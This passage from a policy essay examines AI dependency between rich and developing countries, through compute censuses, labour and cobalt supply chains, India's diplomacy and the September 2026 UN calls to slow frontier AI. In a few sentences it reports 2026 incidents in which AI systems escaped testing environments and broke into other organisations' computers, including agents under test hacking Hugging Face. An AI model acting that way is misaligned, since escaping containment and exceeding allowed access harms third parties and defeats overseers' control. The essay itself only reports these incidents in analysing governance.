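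Marie-Therese Png is more concerned with who governs AI. In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), she argues that international bodies can include Southern delegates without shifting power over agendas, resources and decisions, which she calls the "paradox of participation". She wants people from the Global South to challenge bodies that exclude them, to act as experts on local risks and to build alternatives, such as cooperation among Southern countries.

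Rachel Adams, who heads a research centre on AI governance in South Africa, argues in *The New Empire of AI* (2025) that AI is widening the gap between rich and poor countries, because rich countries collect most of the benefits while drawing on the labour, minerals and data of poor ones.

These writers disagree about who the coloniser is. Kwet names the United States, whereas Couldry and Mejias's account fits a Chinese company as well as an American one. Png notes that observers have described China's digital investments both as neocolonialism and as an alternative to Western domination. The writers also disagree about who loses. For Couldry and Mejias, data colonialism affects a teenager in Ohio as much as one in Nairobi, so giving Kenya more chips might only create another collector of data. More chips and more local ownership would help much more with the problems that Kwet and Adams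 describe.

### Wages in Kenya and cobalt in Congo

AI developers pay people to label examples for models to learn from. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported on three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, that OpenAI had signed in late 2021 with Sama, a San Francisco company that employed labellers in Kenya. The workers labelled passages describing violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama replied that the fee also covered buildings, managers and other costs, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

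These figures cover one company's work for one client. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports more generally that data workers in the Global South earn less and have fewer protections than those in the Global North. A low wage alone does not prove exploitation, since most jobs in Kenya pay less than similar jobs in California. But Prebisch's point about weak organisation applies. More than 150 moderators and labellers voted to form a union in Nairobi in 2023, years after the industry had set its rates.

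Cardoso and Faletto's point about local partners applies in Kenya too. President William Ruto wanted outsourcing companies to bring jobs. After Kenyan workers sued Meta and Sama, he said in December 2024 that his government was changing the law so that nobody could take such companies to court again.

The Democratic Republic of Congo supplies cobalt, a raw material in the traditional sense. It mined about 220,000 of the world's 290,000 tonnes in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. The Chinese company CMOC produced about half of Congo's total. It owns 80% of Tenke Fungurume, one of the largest mines, and Congo's state mining company owns the other 20%. Chinese refineries process most of the ore. Congo's position looks much like that of Prebisch's periphery, except that the centre is China.

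But Congo has shown that a supplier can sometimes improve its terms of trade. In February 2025, when cobalt was unusually cheap, the government suspended exports. It later replaced the ban with a quota of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half what the country mined in 2024. The price more than doubled within a year. Few countries control so much of a market, and Congo may not keep this power for long, because battery makers can switch to designs without cobalt.

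Cobalt mining is weak evidence about AI in particular. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars, phones and laptops, and only a little into data centres, so Congo's miners would be in much the same position without large language models.

### Compute North, South and Desert

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) tried to map which countries have the chips. In October 2023, they searched the websites of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They recorded which Nvidia chips were offered in every cloud region, a cluster of connected data centres that a customer can choose, and then sorted countries by the best chip available for rent.

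| Group | Best chip for rent | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suited to training models | 17, including the United States, China, Japan and India |
| Compute South | V100, better suited to running them | 13, including Brazil, Chile, Malaysia and South Africa |
| Compute Desert | None | All the rest |

They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions had the chips they were looking for. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101. Only regions in the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100, then the newest chip.

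The method shows which types of chip a region has, but not how many. It also leaves out Google's own chips, smaller cloud companies and private clusters. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought American regions probably had more chips of each type, so the true gap may be wider. A country's group is also a poor guide to its place in the supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, was in the Compute South.

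A 2025 census by the same researchers added three European cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the census found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI chips for rent, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The first census had also found older chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Cloud companies may have withdrawn those chips, or the researchers may have stopped counting them.

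The older chips are more useful than the name Compute South suggests. The OECD's *AI compute*, an automated version of the census, classes the V100 as good enough to adapt an existing model as well as run one. Most developers in late-developing countries need chips for this kind of work.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines where data centres are located, who owns them and who supplies the chips. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

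Investment is even more concentrated. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American operators account for 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment, and 56% of the investment in AI projects. Host-country operators account for 19% of the AI investment. The study could not attribute the remaining 25%, so the true shares could be higher.

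### Hosting data centres and renting the cloud

Malaysia has become one of the busiest places in Asia to build data centres, mainly in Johor, the state next to Singapore. It benefited when Singapore paused new construction to protect its power grid. Some investors are local. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists the conglomerate YTL among the companies that have announced AI capacity there. Malaysia gets construction work, rent and taxes, and local companies learn to run large facilities. But Malaysia does not control the supply of chips, and in November 2026 the US government put it on the list of countries that need special permission to buy them.

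In Chile the dispute has been about water. Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, opposed a Google data centre whose original design would have used up to 169 litres a second during a long drought. An environmental court partly reversed the permit in February 2024, and Google later said it would start again with an air-cooled design. The protesters won a concession from Google, which fits Cardoso and Faletto's view that local politics shapes dependence. Chile had no AI chips for rent in the 2025 census, so a country can host large data centres without gaining much AI compute.

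Most countries rent computing power from abroad. The World Bank's *Compute* estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of US cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries almost none. The main customers are therefore rich countries, and the poorest countries' problem is closer to exclusion than to the exploitation alleged by critics of digital colonialism.

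Renting lets a start-up in Accra use a good chip for an afternoon without buying one, while the cloud company handles repairs and security. The price of AI has also fallen fast. According to the Stanford AI Index for 2025, running a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and seven cents two years later. Buyers everywhere shared in this gain from technical progress, which is what the old trade theory predicted and what Prebisch said did not happen. Sellers have also done well, with Nvidia keeping about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit in its 2025 financial year.

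Computing power with a low price in dollars can still be expensive for a poor customer. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) notes that renting chips in Europe from West Africa may be slow, because of weak undersea cables, and several times more expensive relative to local incomes. Brookings cites a Microsoft estimate that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South.

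Renting also leaves a customer exposed to the seller's government. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a 2018 US law lets American police obtain data from American companies wherever they store it. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to worried governments, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often rearrange dependence instead of reducing it. CNAS reaches a similar conclusion about governments' own projects. It tracks 185 of them, and Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of those that build infrastructure. Of the 25 model projects that name the open-weight model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama.

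Running a copy of Llama on a local machine creates much less dependence than renting a service. The number of American suppliers does not measure how much harm any of them could do by leaving.

### Absent from the rules

Dependency writers link AI production to rule-making. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which the countries with the most money and computing power also shape the standards, which then protect their lead. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a government with large data centres on its territory can demand an audit before a company trains a model there, while governments in the Compute Desert have no such data centres to inspect.

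In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI measured countries' exclusion from AI governance by looking at who had joined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

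The count somewhat overstates the exclusion. Some of the seven came from small groups such as the G7, which most rich countries cannot join either. The count also omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all its members adopted, but that recommendation is voluntary and contains little about frontier models.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states. It set the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, and appointed the panel in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Neither body can make binding rules, and the panel may not tell governments what to do. Png's paradox still applies, because countries have gained a place to speak but little power over companies or chips.

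Late-developing countries have also begun to write their own rules, which differ from European ones. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which treats environmental damage as one of four main types of risk, partly because foreign companies have polluted African land by mining and drilling. The European AI Act instead sorts AI systems by how dangerous their uses are. If Africans had helped draft the international texts earlier, they might have included electronic waste and water use, so being absent from the drafting probably does affect what the rules say.

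Countries can also gain influence over AI through the size of their markets. European companies ran only six of the 132 regions in the 2025 census, yet the European Union wrote the most influential AI law because companies want to sell to its 450 million people. India has three times as many people, though they have much less to spend. A large latecomer, or a group of smaller ones with common rules, could gain some of the same power without making chips.

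### The latecomers that caught up

East Asia's growth is the best-known objection to dependency theory. In 1960 South Korea was poorer than much of Latin America. Taiwan licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and when TSMC opened in 1987, the Dutch company Philips owned more than a quarter of it. Both South Korea and Taiwan started as poor suppliers to richer markets, and the AI industry now depends on them for advanced chips and memory.

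This refutes the strongest version of the theory. *Dependency*, a survey of the school by the economist Gabriel Palma, reports that some of its members thought development within world capitalism was impossible, while others looked for a practical strategy. Cardoso and Faletto always expected some dependent countries to grow. Their emphasis on local politics helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments pushed companies to master foreign technology, did better than countries that settled for assembly work. Intel opened a plant in Penang in 1972, and Malaysia still does far more chip packaging and testing than chip design.

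South Korea is now catching up in models as well. SK Telecom led development of A.X K1, which has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, according to CNAS. That works out to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, more than twice that of India's Sarvam 105B. The company trained the model from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips that it had bought.

Critics of compute controls can also cite the East Asian record. South Korea and Taiwan industrialized by buying foreign machines, licensing foreign designs and selling to the United States, which wanted them as allies. A latecomer that cannot buy the best chips lacks one of those means. A treaty like MIRI's, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, would have barred SK Telecom from building its model.

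### What safety rules add to dependence

Dependency theory gives little direct support to the ladder-pulling charge, because it predicts much the same outcome with or without safety rules. OpenAI signed its contracts with Sama before any frontier AI law existed. Congo's mines and Chile's water dispute have nothing to do with compute thresholds. American companies would still run most of the world's rented AI chips if governments repealed every AI safety rule.

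The word "colonialism" can hide differences between the problems people face along the AI supply chain. *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* lists many competing labels, including technocolonialism, data orientalism and platform imperialism. A Kenyan data labeller needs better labour law, a Congolese miner needs safer work and a larger share of the mine's revenue, and a Brazilian bank that rents from Amazon needs a second supplier. Calling all three colonised may help them work together, but it does not identify which of their problems a frontier AI rule would make worse. The term also fits the bank poorly, because colonial governments ruled by force and nobody forces the bank to use Amazon.

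The theory is more useful for predicting how much harm a rule will do once it exists, because a restriction that China can absorb could stop a project in a country with one supplier. Rules can also change who owns data centres. The November 2026 American rule lets many American-owned operators bring chips into Malaysia or Brazil more easily than local companies can. Before that rule, American operators already accounted for 56% of AI data-centre investment outside the United States. If their share now grows faster in countries on the list than in similar countries off it, critics will have good evidence that a security rule deepened dependence.

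## India's position on international AI limits

Indian diplomats attacked the nuclear treaty as unequal for decades, but their successors have been more restrained about frontier AI rules. Indian ministers have asked for access to AI, a say in its governance and the freedom to build Indian models, but none appears to have publicly backed or rejected a specific limit on frontier training. Most of the sharper arguments associated with India come from its columnists and think tanks.

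### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first held in the Global South. About 600,000 people attended, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

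Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI with nuclear power, which the world had seen both destroy and do good, and said AI's effects would also depend on the direction people gave it. His comparison was about how people use a technology, and he did not raise India's old complaint about which countries may have nuclear technology. He also argued that AI would benefit the world only if its makers shared it, and contrasted sharing with the approach of governments and companies that treat AI as a secret strategic asset.

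The summit's declaration moved furthest from the series' original purpose of preventing catastrophes. The table uses counts from Singh and colleagues, except for the Seoul total, which comes from their list of signatories.

| Summit | Mentions of "AI safety" | Endorsed by | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
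| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

India is absent from the Seoul declaration because that text came from a small leaders' session, not because India was protesting. At the same summit, India signed a broader ministerial statement that referred to identifying thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. Its government has therefore accepted the idea of a threshold at least once, though without a number or a penalty.

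The New Delhi declaration refers to "secure and trusted" AI instead of safety, and calls for voluntary measures by industry. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris text. Britain thought it did too little about national security, and the American vice president complained in Paris about excessive regulation. Singh and colleagues credit India with finding wording that Britain, the United States, China and Russia could all accept. This was a diplomatic success, made easier because the declaration did not require any of them to stop doing anything.

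The summit's other agreements also concerned access and use. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam, promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. A charter on spreading AI resources more widely was backed by 25 countries and organisations, far fewer than backed the declaration. Safety appeared mainly in a working group's proposal for an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tests and evaluation methods for the Global South.

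One of the Carnegie India essays says the summit raised the question of how to keep governance from entrenching "the existing concentration of technological capability". This is close to the ladder-pulling charge, but it is a scholar's reading of the summit. Amitabh Kant, a former senior official, made a related complaint in New Delhi that developing countries supply much of the data that trains AI and risk being unable to afford the results, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026). He objected to prices and ownership, which would be a problem even without frontier rules.

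### BRICS and the General Assembly

India had another chance to set out a position in September 2026, when it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. Their declaration called for access to AI, safety, security and international cooperation, especially for the Global South, and promised training in digital skills. It recognised that AI carries risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development. Mithun MK (2026) complained about this omission in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, published in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*.

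The omission is weak evidence of what India wants, because BRICS declarations need the consent of every member, including China, which has its own frontier companies. Diplomats also negotiate most of the text well before the leaders arrive, and the American executives' call to slow down was very recent.

Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, spoke for India alone at the UN General Assembly on 26 September. "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," he said, according to Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He meant that countries should be free to decide which AI models to develop and how to use them. He also warned that misuse of AI was worsening bias, and said that decisions about peace could not exclude "large sections of humanity".

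Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that Germany's foreign minister used the same debate to urge common safety requirements for the most capable models. In his reported remarks, Jaishankar neither made nor rejected such a request. A right to develop national models would conflict with a treaty that stopped India at roughly its present level, but not with a safety test that Indian and American developers both had to pass, unless India claimed a right to ignore the result.

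Four days earlier, Jaishankar had chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York and said that AI must not create new divides. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reports that India urged the group to use its existing platforms to press the Global South's concerns. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's UN ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, called for such oversight in November. The Indian press also reported that India had warned the UN about technology monopolies.

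The government's written policy is consistent with these speeches. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA* (2026) bases India's approach on five principles whose initials spell *manav*, the Hindi word for human. The N stands for national sovereignty. In the paper's paragraph on AI, India asks for the "primacy of Member States" in governing AI and for the UN to help spread AI resources. The paragraph does not mention frontier models, compute thresholds or catastrophic risk.

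No Indian official appears to have used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" about AI, and Jaishankar has stressed how little AI resembles nuclear weapons. At a technology conference in New Delhi on 3 December, he said that "there's no Alamogordo moment, there's no Sputnik moment", according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026). Alamogordo, in New Mexico, was the site of the first nuclear test. He argued that governments once kept such breakthroughs to themselves, whereas companies now sell AI widely and open-source developers give it away. If he is right, a small group of countries could not easily keep AI from anyone. He mentioned that the Houthis in Yemen were already using it.

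### The abstention on AI and nuclear weapons

India abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The resolution covers the risks of using AI in the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, including technical failures, cyberattacks, less time for leaders to decide, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily). It urges states to keep humans in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons and to publish national policies saying so, but it is not legally binding.

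India does not dispute the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that humans would take any decision to use them. According to *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026), India also warned the conference that too much attention to AI's risks could stigmatise technologies that developing countries need.

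Ballawar, who used to work for India's foreign ministry, thinks India abstained because the resolution did not fully reflect the security concerns of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He believes India feared a text that could lead to unequal obligations and wanted one that every state had helped to write. His interpretation fits India's long record on disarmament, but it is not the government's own explanation of its vote.

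India may also have abstained for the simpler reason that it has nuclear weapons and does not want to publish details of how it controls them, however fairly the resolution was drafted. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states over the issue, and India is now on the nuclear side. The abstention is therefore weak evidence of how India would vote on a limit to AI training, because there it would be a country without the technology being asked to forgo it.

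### Chips, models and light rules

India's government has a growing AI programme to protect. In 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, and assigned more than two-fifths of the money to computing power. Start-ups, universities and public bodies rent most of the chips from Indian data-centre companies, and the mission pays part of the bill. By early 2026 the scheme had about 38,000 chips, available at an average of 65 rupees (roughly 70 American cents) an hour, about a third of the commercial rate for an H100.

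At the summit India set a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. The pool mixes several makes and generations, but if all 100,000 were as good as H100s, ran at 40% of their peak speed and worked on a single model, they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty in seven hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, would take 29 days, and one of 10²⁸, the cap Waslekar proposes, would take eight years. India's interests therefore depend heavily on where any cap is set, since a low one would make much of its new capacity useless for training large models and a high one would hardly affect it.

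In practice, no Indian developer could use the whole pool of shared chips. The government has chosen 12 teams to build Indian models, including Sarvam and BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Sarvam's 4,096 chips were about a ninth of the pool's early 2026 total. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes shared computing power as a public good in *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026). Spreading it among many users makes it less likely that one of them will catch up with the frontier.

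India regulates AI lightly at home, with no general AI law and national guidelines that say it does not need one yet. One of the guidelines' seven principles favors responsible innovation over cautious restraint, other things being equal. CFR's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* notes that the guidelines also aim to keep AI from being "concentrated in a handful of firms". The government is much stricter about what people publish. In February 2026 it required labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and gave online platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order.

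A treaty that required licences for large training runs would thus make India impose on its own start-ups a kind of rule it has chosen not to write. Ministers therefore have a domestic reason to resist such a treaty, whether or not they think it is fair.

### The partnership with Washington

During the week of the summit, India joined the American-led supply group Pax Silica and signed an AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States. Hardeep Puri, India's petroleum minister, wrote in the Indian Express that the partnership commits both countries to "pro-innovation approaches" on critical technologies. He presented the partnership and the summit declaration as parts of the same achievement, and said the declaration "rewrites the rules of AI governance".

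In *India and the United States*, the foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan (2026) argues that the United States has the chips, research and companies India needs, while India has the engineers, data and huge market the United States needs. He adds that Google plans to invest $15 billion in an AI centre in the port city of Visakhapatnam. He also says the partnership in effect upgrades India from the middle group of the Biden administration's chip plan, though India never had to obey that plan's cap.

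The partnership makes it awkward for India to object loudly to American chip controls, because doing so might endanger its own supply. India could oppose treaties on global AI governance without quarrelling with Washington, since the White House was also rejecting them when the two governments signed the partnership. Helberg, who leads Pax Silica for Washington, has even adopted the language of dependency. Mohan quotes him as saying that the two agreements reject "weaponised dependency", by which he meant dependence on China.

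India still depends on American decisions. The partnership did not stop Indian users from losing access to Anthropic's most powerful models after the US order of June 2026, and its public terms do not guarantee that India will stay off the US chip-licensing list.

### Build first, or slow the leaders down

Mohan has argued since 2023 that India should not repeat its nuclear mistakes with AI. In a newspaper column that December, he wrote that India had campaigned for disarmament while keeping its own option to build a bomb, and that its indecision had badly hurt it financially and technologically. He also warned against looking for a special Indian "third way". Civilsdaily's *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI* summarises this as a danger of exceptionalism. He argued that science is the same everywhere and that India would do better to work with the United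 States and let private companies lead.

During the New Delhi summit, Mohan (2026) recalled in *The Bhabha Blueprint* that the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha had chaired the first UN conference on peaceful atomic energy in 1955. Bhabha argued there for giving poor countries access to the technology, while Western governments helped him build India's own programme. Mohan concluded that a country must have its own capabilities before it can shape international rules. He wrote that after Bhabha died in 1966, India misjudged nuclear politics and became isolated. China and South Korea started civilian nuclear power later than India and now export reactors.

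South Korea's success in civil nuclear power complicates the charge of nuclear apartheid. The country ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 as a state without nuclear weapons, and could import the reactors and designs from which its engineers learned. India refused to sign and lost most of its suppliers. The latecomer that accepted an unequal rule therefore did better than the one that held out, though South Korea also had a military alliance with the United States. The comparison suggests that India could gain from accepting an AI limit if it got dependable access to chips in return. It also suggests that being cut off does lasting harm, which supports the critics of chip controls.

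India has followed only part of Mohan's advice. It is building capacity and working closely with the United States, as he recommended. But Singh and colleagues describe the New Delhi summit as an opportunity for India to lead a "third way" in AI governance, an ambition he had warned against.

Other analysts, in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), see the argument about slowing down as remote from India's needs. They say India is not yet pushing the frontier, so wider use of AI and its consequences are more urgent. This is reasonable advice for a health or education ministry setting priorities. It is less reassuring about safety, because a country that adopts AI quickly without building frontier models is exposed to their failures and has no control over how their makers test them.

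Analysts also disagree about how much independence India should seek. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. One of the Carnegie India essays suggests that India become hard to replace in part of the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, and use that position in negotiations. That would give India leverage if Washington tightened its controls, but building such an industry takes years.

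Mithun MK wants India to act sooner. In the *Pioneer* article, he cites incidents in 2026 in which AI systems escaped from testing environments and broke into other organisations' computers. He proposes a temporary pause, with outside inspectors inside the frontier companies. Governments would agree on a fixed review date and on capability thresholds that trigger further tests or a halt. He insists that India pair this with wider access to AI, public computing power and local-language systems, because otherwise a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

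Capability thresholds and a review date would avoid the nuclear treaty's fixed cut-off and indefinite extension. The promise of access is the weak point, because Mithun MK does not specify who would supply the computing power, or what India could do if the leaders accepted the pause and then failed to share. He also criticizes his own government, writing that it has built "forums, missions and declarations" without making the case for slowing any technical progress.

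Waslekar thinks India has the standing to demand restraint because it supplies the leading companies with customers, talent and data. He also cites national security, since terrorists could use advanced models to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. He thus reverses the usual argument by treating global rules as protection for a latecomer. India's leverage may be smaller than he hopes, because its market matters more to a company's future than to its present income. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week, but OpenAI had been giving them a year of its cheaper paid plan for free.

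Several other writers want India to develop its own AI safety expertise. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) calls for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access. Balaraman Ravindran's view carries some weight because he chaired the committee that drafted India's guidelines. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argues that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". The government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, as a network of universities and other partners, but Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) treats India as still lacking a proper one. It warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers".

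A testing institute would be India's cheapest remedy for having to follow AI rules that other countries write. It would cost far less than a frontier model, and its staff could challenge a threshold with their own evidence. But technical skill alone would not give India a vote on those rules, and the institute would need access to models that private American companies control.

### Excluded country or aspiring insider

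India's position varies with the forum and the issue. At the UN, its ministers speak for countries that have been left out. In Washington, they negotiate for a better place in an American supply chain. On nuclear weapons, India protects its own freedom as a state that already has them. These positions are consistent if the government mainly wants to give India more power and more choices, and if its objection to an unequal rule depends partly on whether the rule would disadvantage India.

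The nuclear precedent supports this reading. CFR's *India and Security Norms in the Liberal International Order* describes the 2005–08 agreement with the United States as India's "partial accommodation" with the nuclear order. India took the exemption and then applied to join the suppliers' group that had shut it out. It is now seeking a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and campaigning for a temporary one for 2028–29. IANS's *AI, maritime security priorities in India's pursuit of UNSC election* (2026) lists AI among India's stated priorities for that campaign.

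India's complaint can be sincere even if India wants to be an insider. The country has more than a sixth of the world's people, so its exclusion from the group that writes frontier rules would be a serious defect in those rules even if its motives were entirely selfish. India has also shared some of its influence. It gave more than 100 countries a part in the summit's working groups (Press Information Bureau, 2026) and pressed for AI resources that smaller countries could use.

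India's success would not automatically help other developing countries. Mohan argues that much of the Global South lives in India, so faster development there would benefit the Global South directly and provide a model for others. People in India would benefit directly, but a government in Nairobi or Dhaka would still have to find its own chips, and it could end up following rules that India had helped to write.

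## The September 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and the answers of developing countries

Indian ministers have neither backed nor rejected a limit on frontier training. Several other developing countries came closer to taking a side in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies and a group of mainly European governments brought the question to the UN.

### What the companies and governments wanted

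The calls followed a summer of safety incidents. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Early in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if the heads of three arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he was already in close contact with leaders abroad. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for slower development before they addressed the UN.

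On 21 September Finland and Norway launched an appeal to other governments. Its requests, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), are these:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
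3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call would not directly slow anyone down. It repeats a warning that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks, but it sets no limit on compute and does not restrict chip sales. It would therefore restrict a developer in Nairobi or Bangalore very little. Mandatory testing would cost such a developer money only if its models counted as frontier models, a term the Call does not define. The leaders also wrote that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They offered poorer countries help with checking models, but did not mention chips or help with building models.

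Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye signed, as did Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which industrialised late but are now rich. The other 12 countries were Australia, Canada and ten in Europe. No leader from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at launch. Four days later, 26 countries had signed, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

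The Security Council met on AI on 23 September. *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gave the planned order of speakers as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, then Altman, then Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue by video. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei told ministers that companies could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Aguirre's summary, the executives asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, so the Council did not hear a proposal for a cap either.

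Aguirre, who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, wanted much more. He called on every country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut companies out of its market if they fail basic safety requirements. Licensing before development could be a heavy burden for a small latecomer. But a government can close its market without owning any chips. If companies expect to grow in India or Nigeria, a threat by either country to close its market would influence them more than one from Finland.

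### How the replies differ

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his farewell speech to call for "responsible pacing". He also compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Most speakers from developing countries took roughly the same position. The table sorts the main replies by the version of the ladder-pulling charge they most resemble. The quotations and summaries come from Dunya News, Jahangir and Hendrix, Geo News and Prokerala.

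| Country | Objection or request | Version of the charge | Attitude to limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A few set the pace while restrictions hold others back | Fixed ranking; voice | Supports them on conditions |
| Nigeria | Fear deciding its technological future | Fixed ranking, loosely | Hostile |
| DR Congo | Being "mere users" and receiving other people's standards | Dependence; voice | Wants a part in writing them |
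| Barbados | Rules that some states had no chance to shape | Voice | Wants rules |
| South Africa | Rules made without an African stake | Voice | Signed the Call |
| Malaysia | Hosting data centres while others take the decisions | Dependence | No stated view on frontier limits |
| Bangladesh | A digital divide turning into an AI divide | Fixed ranking | No stated view on frontier limits |
| Belize | Depending on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere" | Dependence; voice | Says national laws are not enough |

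None of these speakers made the most hostile version of the charge, that the leaders are using safety as cover. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest, but he spoke only about what a safety agenda could become.

In his speech, Dar said people must stay in control of "limiting the speed and nature" of AI's future capabilities, which accepts the principle behind a slowdown. His objection was to who would decide. He said decisions about risks that everyone bears "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", and he wanted forums open to all states under the UN, Geo News reports. He was speaking at the UN Security Council, where five of the 15 members have a permanent seat and a veto. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan's temporary seat was due to expire at the end of the year.

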